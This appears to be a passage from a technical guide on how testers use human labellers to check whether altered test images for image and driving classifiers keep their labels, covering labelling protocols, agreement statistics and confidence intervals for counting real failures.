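If labelers can choose only digits, they have to call an unreadable smudge a digit, and some will pick the original label by chance. A "none of these" option prevents this. Labelers also need a way to report ambiguity, because two labels fit an image halfway between a 5 and a 6. If one option covers both cases, the tester can't distinguish an image for which every output is wrong from one for which two outputs are defensible.

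People differ in how readily they choose an "ambiguous" option, and a cautious labeller may choose it for any untidy digit. Experiments on human vision usually avoid this problem by forcing a choice. For example, participants in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* had to guess if they were unsure. A tester can get both a forced choice and a judgement of ambiguity by asking for the best label first and then asking whether any other label fits equally well.

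Some people favour options in a certain position. Peterson and colleagues arranged the ten labels around the image and shuffled their positions between participants so that this habit would not favour one class.

When a list of classes is too long for people to learn, researchers can merge the classes into broader ones. *SATBench* (2022), a study of speed and accuracy in recognising objects, considers it unworkable for people to memorise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it uses the 16 broad classes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. That paper merged more than a hundred dog breeds into "dog", for example. People find such classes natural, but merging hides some label changes. If an alteration turns a German shepherd into a husky, people will still answer "dog".

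A shortlist shows people only a few of the fine classes. Riccio and Tonella offered the expected class, the class that the model had predicted for that image, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* replaces the single predicted class with the eight classes that the model predicted most often across the whole task. This is better because the list no longer reveals the model's prediction for that image. If many people choose "another real-world object", the tester can ask them to type what they see.

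Labellers should not see the source image, its label, the model's output or the strength of the transformation, and file names such as "5_rotated_40.png" can reveal these. The exception is the two-stage labelling described for fog, where labellers see the clear photograph second.

### Recruiting and checking labellers

Crowdworkers can label images quickly and cheaply. Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them $1.50 each to label 200 images, which took about 15 minutes. The 51 answers for one image cost about 38 cents before the website's fees, but the workers earned only about $6 an hour.

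*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* tested people in a laboratory rather than on Mechanical Turk, because Mechanical Turk did not allow enough control over viewing times, screen settings, viewing angles or attention. Such control matters for changes in brightness and contrast, since a dim phone can hide a faint road line that a good monitor shows. It probably matters little for reading a rotated digit.

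Labellers also need to know the classes. Ollikka and colleagues avoided pairs of names that non-specialists would confuse, such as golden retriever and labrador. A tester of traffic sign classifiers can't leave out difficult classes, so they should recruit people who know the relevant country's signs.

An attention check is an image with an obvious answer, placed among the others to catch people who click at random. Peterson and colleagues included one every 20 images and removed the 14 participants who got fewer than 75% of them right. Each person saw ten checks, so passing required at least eight correct answers. Someone choosing at random among ten labels has less than a one in a million chance of passing, compared with about 5% for a yes-or-no question. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* describes surveys with only one check, usually with 11 options,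 so about one in 11 people clicking at random would pass.

Attention checks miss attentive people who have misunderstood the task, so Hu and colleagues also used qualification tests in their car experiment.

The answer to a check on labellers must be obvious to everyone. If a tester used a blurred 5 as a check and removed everyone who read it as a 6, the remaining labellers would be those inclined to see the original label, and the study would overstate how often labels survive. A rule based on unaltered images avoids this problem. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), which had people name objects in noisy photographs, singles out participants who scored below 50% on the noise-free ones, where guessing among the 16 classes would have given about 6%.

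### Showing each person only one version

Someone who has seen a clear photograph may recognise its blurred copy from memory, so the copy will seem to have kept its label. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, call this a memory effect. They started with the most distorted version of each image and showed a milder one later only if the person got it wrong. If the person got it right, they assumed the person would also recognise every milder version. This saves time, but a lucky guess counts for every milder version, and with eight classes, a random guess is right one time in eight.

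A safer method is to divide the labellers into groups and give each group a different version:

| Source image | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | original | blurred | rotated |
| B | blurred | rotated | original |
| C | rotated | original | blurred |

Every group of labelers sees each source image once and each transformation equally often, so a careless group lowers the results for every transformation by about the same amount. Each person should see the images in a random order, because people get better with practice and worse as they tire.

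### Brief or unlimited viewing

The experiments in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* used the same 200-millisecond view and noise mask as the car experiment, then gave participants 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The short view was meant to make the comparison with neural networks fair, because the networks processed each image in a single pass. A tester who wants the true label has no reason to limit viewing time, because the label should reflect what people see when they have time to look carefully.

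Ollikka and colleagues measured how much a time limit affects people's labels. They showed participants computer-generated objects, either upright or from unusual angles, and gave them two names to choose from. Participants later labelled the same images with no time limit.

| Viewing time | Upright objects | Objects at unusual angles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
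| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |

At 150 milliseconds, people did as well on upright objects as they did with unlimited time, but they scored almost ten points lower on objects at an unusual angle. With unlimited time, that drop disappeared. A tester who used upright objects as controls at 150 milliseconds wouldn't notice that the viewing time was too short, and would blame the angle for the drop. Controls therefore can't correct for too short a viewing time, because altered images may need more time than the originals.

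The true effect of the short view is larger than it appears in the table, because people who guess between two names are right half the time. If people recognise a share r of the objects and guess the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2, so an accuracy of 88.4% means they recognised only about 77% of the objects. People in the unlimited condition may have done better because they had already seen the images once, although Ollikka and colleagues expected this effect to be negligible.

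Other experiments also suggest that time matters most for difficult images. In Dodge and Karam's test with eight easy classes, people labelled 99.3% of unaltered photographs correctly after 100 milliseconds. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that accuracy on its recognition task at 100 milliseconds was already about 92% of that at two seconds. But for image fragments that are only just recognisable, *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports recognition rates of 32% at 200 milliseconds and 46% at 500. The rate was even higher with unlimited time than with two seconds.

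Experiments that show images for 200 milliseconds, including those of Hu and colleagues, therefore probably set stricter limits on alteration than experiments with unlimited viewing time would. A tester who uses these limits will discard some images whose labels are still correct. Brief viewing is the right choice when the task allows only a glance, as when a driver checks a sign while overtaking.

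A deadline can also make people give a wrong answer, or none, when an image's original label still applies. *SATBench* attributes its participants' lower accuracy to having very little time to respond. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* counted missing answers as wrong, which affected about 1.9% of trials. A tester should record these answers as missing, because failing to respond in time does not show that the label no longer applies.

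### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of images to which two people give the same label. In this invented example, two people have labelled the same 100 altered 5s:

| | Second person: 5 | Second person: 6 | Second person: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: 5 | 70 | 4 | 2 | 76 |
| First person: 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| First person: none | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 78 | 14 | 8 | 100 |

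They agree on 70 + 9 + 5 = 84 images, so raw agreement is 84%. But both answer "5" most of the time, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the images. If they gave the same answers in a random order, the expected agreement would be

0.76 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.09 × 0.08 = 0.62

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

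Here κ is (0.84 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when few labels have changed. Suppose two people label 100 altered images of the digit 5, and both answer "5" for 94 of them. For each of the other six, one person answers "5" and the other "6", with each person answering "6" three times. Raw agreement is 94%, but κ is −0.03. The tester wants to know which images' labels have changed, and the two people never agree on one.

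Ollikka and colleagues apply the same formula after marking each answer right or wrong. Two people who answer "6" and "none" for an altered 5 then count as agreeing, because both are wrong. In the table, this raises κ slightly, to 0.60. This is a reasonable way to compare patterns of error, but a tester who needs a new label should compare the answers themselves.

When κ is low, checking how well the same people agree on the unaltered controls helps identify the cause. If they agree on nearly all the controls, the altered images are probably hard to label. If they disagree on the controls too, the problem is with the instructions or the labellers.

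### Majority, unanimity or the full distribution

The tester can turn several answers into a label in different ways:

| Answers from ten people | Majority | Unanimity | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "5" | 5 | 5 | 5: 100% |
| Eight "5", two "6" | 5 | disputed | 5: 80%, 6: 20% |
| Five "5", five "6" | tie | disputed | 5: 50%, 6: 50% |
| Four "5", three "6", three "none" | no majority | disputed | 5: 40%, 6: 30%, none: 30% |

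A majority vote gives most images a label and tolerates occasional mistakes by labellers. But the resulting label doesn't show how close the vote was, and a close vote could easily have gone the other way. If 60% of people would read an image as a 5 and 40% as a 6, most of a group of five labellers will choose 6 about 32% of the time.

Requiring every labeller to agree produces more reliable labels, but the requirement gets stricter as the number of labellers grows. If each person mislabels 3% of clear images, five people will all agree on 86% of them, and 51 people on 21%. Requiring a fixed share to agree, such as 90%, makes it easier to compare studies with different numbers of labellers.

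Peterson and colleagues argue for keeping the full distribution of people's labels. A single label fully describes an image only if no other label could be right, which is clearly untrue of some CIFAR-10 photographs. When they trained networks on the distributions instead of single labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar photographs. The minority answers therefore contain useful information about the images.

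*A Forgotten Danger in DNN Supervision Testing* (Weiss, Gómez and Tonella, 2022) addresses how to generate and detect "true ambiguity". A truly ambiguous image has more than one defensible label, and adding more labellers will not settle it. Labellers' answers for such an image usually concentrate on two classes, such as 5 and 6, whereas random clicks spread over all ten digits. A tester can add a few images deliberately drawn to fall between two digits. Labellers who mark these as clear are not using the "ambiguous" option as intended.

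With the full distribution of answers, the tester can accept every label that a reasonable share of people chose, say 10%. For the image with five answers each for 5 and 6, either output passes and an output of 3 still fails. This method requires many answers per image. If 10% of people would choose a certain label, there is a 59% chance that nobody in a group of five chooses it, but less than a 1% chance in a group of 51. To save money, the tester can collect three answers for every image and more only where those three differ. This will miss some ambiguous images, because three people agree by chance on 37% of images that divide people 70 to 30.

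### What happens when testers discard disputed images

Many studies drop images that labellers disagree on, but this can bias the results. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* finds that as classifiers become more accurate, the images they still get wrong tend to have less certain labels. Dropping the disputed images therefore removes a larger share of an accurate classifier's errors than of its correct answers.

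Suppose people agree on the label for 800 of 1,000 altered images and disagree on the other 200. The model's output differs from the stored label on 40 of the agreed images and 60 of the disputed ones. Its error rate is 10% on the full set and 5% without the disputed images. Neither figure is necessarily right, because some of the 60 outputs may be defensible. The tester should report results for the two groups separately.

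The bias can also distort a comparison between generators. Riccio and Tonella's two assessors disagreed about half of the 20 ImageNet images from the generator Sinvad. They judged six of the other ten valid, which gives the reported 60%. But the share for all 20 images could be from 30% to 80%, depending on the disputed ones. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* keeps disputed images in the total but doesn't count them as valid. For one MNIST generator, it reports 73 valid images out of 99, or 74%. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

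A third person can settle disagreements that come from slips or misread instructions. This person should label the image without seeing the earlier answers. If the image itself is ambiguous, a third answer only decides which of two defensible labels the tester records, so it is better to mark the image as ambiguous.

### Labelling images for driving models

Road images are harder to label than digits because people can't look at a road and say that the front wheels should turn 1.3 degrees to the left. Riccio and Tonella suggest extending their method to steering by setting an error threshold, but the tester would still need a correct angle to measure the error against. The tester therefore has to ask a question that people can answer by looking at the image, or record how people steer.

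The simplest question is whether the driver should steer left, go straight or steer right, with "cannot tell" as a further option. The tester can use the answers to catch a model that turns the wrong way, but not to detect an alteration that makes a gentle left bend look sharp, because people answer "left" for both the original and the altered image. On very gentle left bends, people will probably be divided between "left" and "straight", and the tester should accept both.

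A more sensitive method is to show the source and follow-up images side by side and ask in which one the driver should steer further to the left, with "no difference" as an option. This tests label preservation directly, but it breaks the rule about hiding the source image, and people who recognise the same road may answer "no difference" without looking closely. The tester can check for this by including pairs whose correct angles differ by a known amount. For example, sliding the picture by 100 pixels changes the correct angle by about 2.7 degrees, by the earlier estimate. If people miss that difference, their "no difference" answers for foggy images are weak evidence that the fog preserved the label.

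To get an acceptable range, the tester can draw the car's predicted path on the image and let people move it with a slider. They mark the leftmost and rightmost paths that they would consider good driving. If the path ends 20 metres ahead and a labeller allows it to move by half a metre to either side, the formulas used earlier for an off-centre car convert this into about 0.4 degrees at the front wheels in each direction. Suppose five people mark these limits, in degrees from the recorded angle, with left as negative:

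| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left limit | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Right limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The median limits give a range from −0.5 to 0.4 degrees, and one unusually strict or lenient person barely affects them. Unaltered images again serve as controls. If the angle the human driver used often falls outside the range for these images, the program is probably drawing the paths wrongly. The slider should start at a random position, because people tend to leave it near where they find it.

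Ratings of a model's predictions, like those Deng and colleagues collected for their speed rules, are harder to reuse than an acceptable range, which works for any model. A rating applies only to the prediction that was rated, so the tester has to collect new ratings for every new model.

The tester can ask labellers for the highest speed at which they would drive in the scene. The tester can then set a cautious upper limit by taking a low value from the answers, such as the speed that nine out of ten labellers would be willing to drive. Labellers need to see several seconds of video, because a single image gives little sense of how fast the car is moving.

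The most direct method is to have people drive the altered scene in a simulator. The tester applies the transformation to every image on the driver's screen and records the steering and speed. Each person should drive a given road only once, because a driver who knows the road can steer partly from memory. Different groups should therefore drive the clear and altered versions.

People steer differently even in clear conditions, so the clear drives show how much variation to expect. Suppose ten people take a bend in clear weather with an average steering angle of 4.0 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.6. Ten others take it in fog with an average of 4.2 degrees and the same standard deviation. The standard error of the difference is about 0.27 degrees, so the drives give no evidence that fog changed the correct angle. But there are too few drives to rule out a change of half a degree, which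 matters if the steering tolerance is that small.

A driver's steering changes the view, so two people rarely see the same image, and the tester has to compare their steering at the same point on the road. If the picture is shifted sideways, drivers may drift at first and then learn to correct for it. A model that treats every image separately can't learn this, so the drivers' first few seconds of steering are the fairer comparison with the model.

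## Counting how many reported failures are real

Once people have labelled the altered images, the tester can count how many reported failures are real. DeepHunter's 98% figure covers all its mutated images, not only those reported as errors, and DeepTest's own developers reported its figure of 2.1% false positives. Riccio and Tonella made a broader count by having crowdworkers label the output of five generators.

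### Five generators and 220 assessors

Two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, alter pixels directly. The other three change a description of the image and then redraw it:

- Sinvad compresses an image into a short list of numbers, adds a random amount to one of them, and turns the list back into an image.
- Feature Perturbations changes values in the early layers of an image-generating network, which control high-level features of the picture.
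- DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella had built themselves, converts a digit into curves and moves the points that control their shape.

Each tool made 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN. All except DeepJanus also made 20 misclassified images of pizza for ImageNet. The 220 assessors answered 110 surveys, so two people labelled each image. If they disagreed about whether an image was valid, Riccio and Tonella discarded it.

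In the table, "valid" is the share of undisputed images that both assessors considered valid. "Kept" is the share of those valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST kept | SVHN valid | SVHN kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
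| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Generators with high validity often preserve labels poorly. Every undisputed Sinvad image for MNIST was a recognisable digit, but 42% of them were no longer 5s. Riccio and Tonella attribute Sinvad's poor results on SVHN and ImageNet to the lack of a limit on the values inside its generative network. Feature Perturbations keeps such values within the range seen in training, but it preserved even fewer labels than Sinvad on MNIST, so this limit is not enough to preserve labels.

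### From percentages to counts

The percentages have different denominators, so a tester who wants the number of real failures has to convert them into counts. Of Sinvad's 100 reported misclassifications on SVHN, the assessors agreed that 67 were valid and 7 invalid, and disagreed about the other 26. Nine percent of the valid images had kept their label, so about 6 images had kept it and about 61 had changed class.

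Riccio and Tonella publish the numbers of valid and invalid images, but the split between 6 and 61 is arithmetic from their percentages. The denominator appears to be right, since 6/67 does round to 9%, and the other tools' percentages also match whole numbers of valid images. The same calculation for all five tools on SVHN gives:

| Generator | Label kept | Class changed | Invalid | Disputed | Possible range of confirmed failures |
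|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 41 | 11 | 16 | 32 | 41–73 |
| DLFuzz | 35 | 35 | 3 | 27 | 35–62 |
| Sinvad | 6 | 61 | 7 | 26 | 6–32 |
| Feature Perturbations | 28 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 28–53 |
| DeepJanus | 4 | 42 | 30 | 24 | 4–28 |
| All | 114 | 182 | 70 | 134 | 114–248 |

The lower end of each range counts all disputed images as false positives, and the upper end counts them all as real failures. Across all tools, between 23% and 50% of the reported SVHN failures were real. The published average of 38% is a share of the valid images only, excluding both invalid and disputed ones.

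The upper limits may be too low because Riccio and Tonella define agreement by whether both assessors considered the image valid. An image that one assessor read as a 5 and the other as a 3 therefore counts as agreed, and may be listed as having changed class. A tester repeating the study should count such an image as disputed.

The classifier may also have been wrong about some of the images that changed class, but Riccio and Tonella do not report how often its output matched the new label. People have already labelled these images, so this check would require no further labelling.

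In their slides on the study, Riccio and Tonella give overall averages of 88% valid images and 69% preserved labels. These figures match a simple average over the 14 combinations of tool and dataset, so a combination with 20 pizza images counts as much as one with 100 digit images. If each image counts equally instead, about 537 of the 1,080 reported failures (50%) were valid and had kept their label. If all 166 disputed images were also real failures, the share would be 65%.

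### One digit, one food and no controls

All the digits started as 5s, so the results may not hold for other classes. Closing one curve can turn a 5 into a 6, while turning a 0 into another digit usually takes a larger change. The only ImageNet class was pizza, which may be unusually easy. In a later benchmark, people confirmed 86% of one generator's reported failures for pizza but only 53% for teddy bears.

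The ImageNet samples were also small. Sinvad's 83% means that five of six valid images kept their label, and six images are too few to tell a good generator from a mediocre one. Its other 14 images were invalid or disputed.

Riccio and Tonella describe one attention-check image in each survey but no wider set of unaltered images as controls. The lack of controls matters most for SVHN, where assessors disagreed about the validity of 27% of the images, compared with 4% for MNIST. Part of the difficulty may come from the dataset rather than the generators, as with the blurred house numbers in the earlier example.

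### Why DLFuzz kept only half of its SVHN labels

DLFuzz's result on SVHN is surprising because the tool makes small pixel changes and preserved the labels of 99% of its valid MNIST images. The study does not explain the result, but several causes are plausible.

People may have named a neighbouring digit. If a house number reads 52 and the image is centred on the 5, someone might answer 2, especially if the 5 is faint. The image would be valid, but it would count as having changed class even if DLFuzz had altered nothing important.

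The assessors may also have found the digits hard to read. If each assessor independently read 71% of the images as 5s, and an image counted as having kept its label only when both read it as a 5, then about 50% of the images (0.71²) would have kept their label. This explanation works only if the count included images on which the two assessors named different digits.

Small changes may also have added up, because, as Riccio and Tonella point out, the pixel-altering tools either have no distance limit or apply one to each change separately. A white MNIST digit still stands out against a slightly noisy black background, but a house number in SVHN may start with much less contrast. The SVHN version of DLFuzz extended the original tool, so a coding mistake is also possible, although there is no evidence of one in the results.

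DeepXplore's results make the source images a likely cause. Of its 100 images, 41 were confirmed failures, compared with 35 for DLFuzz, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap is wider among valid images, where DeepXplore kept the label in 79% and DLFuzz in 50%, because DeepXplore made more images that nobody could read and so had fewer valid ones.

The simplest way to find the cause would be to have people label the 100 source images. If they read only about half as 5s, the dataset is the cause. If they read nearly all as 5s, DLFuzz's changes must be larger or more damaging than they seem.

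### Generative models that report more failures but find fewer

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* compares three types of image-generating network under the same search procedure. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses images and rebuilds them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images that another network can't tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it step by step.

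Each generator started from 100 source images per task. The search made random changes to the numbers that the network turns into an image, kept the variants that made the classifier least confident, and stopped at the first misclassified image. It ran once with small initial changes and once with initial changes ten times as large. Two of the 364 assessors again labelled each resulting image.

For the larger changes, the table gives how many of all reported failures the assessors considered valid and read as the original class. Images they disagreed about do not count as confirmed, so these numbers are lower limits.

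| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model has the fewest confirmed failures on SVHN, but a tester who counted only reported failures would choose it because it has the most. The GAN has almost four times as many confirmed failures as the diffusion model, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The GAN's lead over the VAE could be due to chance.

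On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is clearly the best. According to the paper's text, it preserves up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN, but the paper's table gives 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about seven. The text may have mistakenly used the difference between the two numbers, which is 32.

The paper concludes that larger changes speed up the search without clearly harming validity or label preservation, but the totals only partly support this. Across all tasks and generators, larger changes raised reported failures from 715 to 1,104, but confirmed failures only from 271 to 363. For the diffusion model on SVHN, reported failures rose from 66 to 95 while confirmed failures fell from 15 to 4, so a tester who tuned that generator by its reported failures would have ended up with fewer confirmed ones.

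Some labels may have been wrong before the images were altered. The VAE starts with a labelled photograph or digit, but the GAN and the diffusion model generate their source images from a class name or a text prompt. The search accepts a generated image if the classifier under test gives it the expected label. If the expected label is 5 but the generated image looks more like a 6, and the classifier outputs 5, the test starts with a wrong label. People should therefore label generated source images as well as the altered ones.

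*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports a similar gap for ImageNet. Its own tool, HyNeA, caused a misclassification every time, and an older GAN-based tool, Mimicry, did so in 82% to 95% of cases. But people judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 29% of Mimicry's. The figure was 46% for a third tool, GIFTbench, which matches the benchmark's diffusion generator in most respects, but the survey included only four of its images. Agreement among the 20 respondents was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. This measure corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but works for more than two people.

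*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) compares generators by how many source images they use for each failure that people accept. With no restriction on its internal numbers, the generator used 42 source images for each accepted MNIST failure, and people accepted 11 of 25 failures. When the program adjusted the restriction for each source image, it produced 15 accepted failures from 161 source images, or about 11 source images per accepted failure. The two assessors saw the source class and judged whether the image was a valid example of it, so the acceptance rate may be too high.

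### Estimating the total from a sample

A tester with hundreds or thousands of reported failures does not have to label them all. A random sample gives an estimate of how many are real:

1. List every reported failure and let a program pick the sample at random. Choosing the most striking images, or the first ones the generator made, would bias the result.
2. Have people label the sample without seeing the expected label or the model's output, mixed with controls.
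3. Count a failure as real if people agree on a label and the model's output differs from it. Keep a separate count of disputed images.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the share of real failures.
5. Multiply both ends of the interval by the number of reported failures.

Suppose a test reports 500 failures, and people confirm 62 of a sample of 100. The Wilson interval is a good choice for step 4 because it also works for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. If p is the confirmed share and n the size of the sample, its two ends are

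[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.62 and n = 100, this becomes

(0.639 ± 0.097) / 1.038

which gives about 52% to 71%, or 261 to 355 of the 500 failures. The formula assumes that the total is much larger than the sample. Here the sample is a fifth of the total, so a more exact calculation would narrow the interval slightly, to about 53% to 70%.

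Sinvad kept five of six labels on ImageNet, for which the same formula gives a range of 44% to 97%. Feature Perturbations kept 20 of 20, which gives 84% to 100%. A simpler formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 100% to 100% for the second result, even though 20 images can't prove that the tool never loses a label.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If people disagreed about 8 of the 100 images, and those 8 are not among the 62 confirmed failures, the sample could contain anywhere from 62 to 70 real failures. The interval for 70 runs from 60% to 78%. Allowing for both sampling error and disagreement, between 52% and 78% of the reported failures are real.

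Failures that come from the same source image are not independent. If a generator made 500 failures from 20 source images, one badly drawn digit could account for 25 of them. The tester can pick one failure at random from each source image, which gives each source equal weight, or use a confidence interval that accounts for the grouping by source image.

The precision of the estimated share of real failures depends much more on how many failures are checked than on how many the test reported. Halving the width of the confidence interval requires checking about four times as many failures, whether the test reported 5,000 or 100,000. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes 561,267 tests of language models, about 18% of which violated a metamorphic relation. Of 967 randomly chosen violations checked by hand, 62% were true failures. If those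 967 were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 59% to 65%.

Valle and colleagues sampled 192 of the 7,899 failures from their robot tests, choosing the sample size with Cochran's formula, a standard method. At 95% confidence, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Two experts each spent about 1.5 hours describing the sampled failures. At that rate, the full set would have taken each of them more than 60 hours.

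The sample was chosen to show what kinds of failure occurred, across many models, tasks and relations. Half of it came from violated relations and half from a separate check of whether the robot had completed its task. This is a sensible way to find varied failures, but a share calculated from such a sample doesn't apply to the whole set until the tester weights each group by its real size.

### Sampling the tests that passed

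Missed failures are among the tests that passed, and leaving them out can reverse a comparison between two models. In this invented example, two classifiers receive the same 1,000 altered digits, of which 50 now clearly show a different digit:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 950 images that kept their label | 20 | 40 |
| Output on the 50 images that changed class | new label | old label |
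| Reported failures | 70 | 40 |
| Outputs that are actually wrong | 20 | 90 |

Model A classifies the changed digits correctly, but the test counts these answers as 50 failures. Model B still gives the original labels, which are now wrong, and passes. Tramèr and colleagues found real models that behaved like model B. If people labelled only the reported failures, model A's count would fall to the correct 20, but model B's would stay at 40, less than half the true number.

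To estimate missed failures, the tester draws a random sample of passes and has people label them the same way. Suppose the 500 reported failures came from 10,000 altered images, so 9,500 passed. People label 300 of the passes and find that the model was wrong on 3. The best single estimate is therefore 95 missed failures, or 1% of 9,500. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 300 is about 0.3% to 2.9%, which gives a range of 32 to 275 missed failures.

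Together with the estimated 310 real failures among those reported, this suggests that the test caught 310 of 405 wrong outputs, or 77%. The tester could not calculate this figure without the sample of passes. Even if people had found no wrong outputs among the 300 sampled passes, the test could still have missed up to about 95 failures, at 95% confidence.

Missed failures are rare in most tests, so it helps to look where they are likely. Suppose 9,000 of the passes come from mild changes and 500 from strong ones. The tester labels 150 of each and finds no wrong outputs among the mild changes and 15 among the strong ones. The estimate for the whole set is

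9,000 × 0/150 + 500 × 15/150 = 50

Combining the two samples first would give 15 out of 300, or 5%, and an estimate of 475. This estimate is far too high because strong changes make up half of the sample but only about a twentieth of the passes.

Some generators save no passes. For example, the search in the generative benchmark tries 25 images per round and returns only the first misclassified one. A tester using such a tool should make it save a random sample of the images it rejects, so that there are passes to label.

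Wide tolerances also produce missed failures. Valle and colleagues ran their separate check of task completion on every altered test, so their results show how often a robot passed the metamorphic relation but failed its task:

| Allowed difference between paths | Tests that passed the relation | Passed the relation but failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 2,138 | 640 (30%) |
| 0.2 m | 4,810 | 1,776 (37%) |
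| 0.3 m | 7,020 | 2,877 (41%) |

The robots failed their task in 4,295 of the 9,320 tests. The relations missed 15% of these failures at the strictest threshold and 67% at the loosest. These figures are rough because one of the five relations uses an instruction not to do the task. A robot that obeys could fail the completion check, depending on how Valle and colleagues applied that check.

Testers should also check what a paper means by a false positive or a false negative. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) counts a false negative when two captions violate the relation but the tool doesn't report it, and a false positive when the captions satisfy the relation but the tool reports a violation. Error rates based on these definitions measure how well the tool compares two captions, not whether the relation was right for the altered image, so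 a tool could score perfectly and still report many correct captions as failures.

### The record an assessor needs

An assessor can't judge a report of 500 failures without knowing how the tester got them. The record below uses the example of 10,000 altered images. The transformation is blur, and the settings are invented.

| Item | What the tester should record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The expected output for each class, and whether the test compares it with the stored label or the earlier output | Blurred digit keeps its stored label, for all ten digits |
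| Limits and their source | The range of each transformation parameter, the order of combined changes, and the evidence for the range | Blur up to 3 pixels wide, from a recognition experiment on the same dataset |
| Screening threshold | The metric or model, its threshold, and both of its error rates on images kept for checking | SSIM of at least 0.6, which accepts 20% of images with lost labels and rejects 10% of good ones |
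| Labelling protocol | The question, answer options, viewing time, number of people per image, controls, and rule for disputes | "Which digit is this?", with "none of these", unlimited time, three people per image, blurred and original images mixed, disputes reported separately |
| Sample of failures | How the tester drew it, its size, and the number confirmed, false and disputed | 100 of 500 at random: 62 confirmed, 30 false, 8 disputed |
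| Sample of passes | The same details for tests that passed | 300 of 9,500 at random: 3 wrong outputs |
| Intervals | The estimated totals, with the confidence level and the treatment of disputes | At 95%, 261–355 real failures, or up to 390 if the disputed images are real; 32–275 missed failures |

The tester should also keep the images, the model's outputs and each person's answers. Another assessor can then recount the failures under a different rule for disputed images without paying for new labels.
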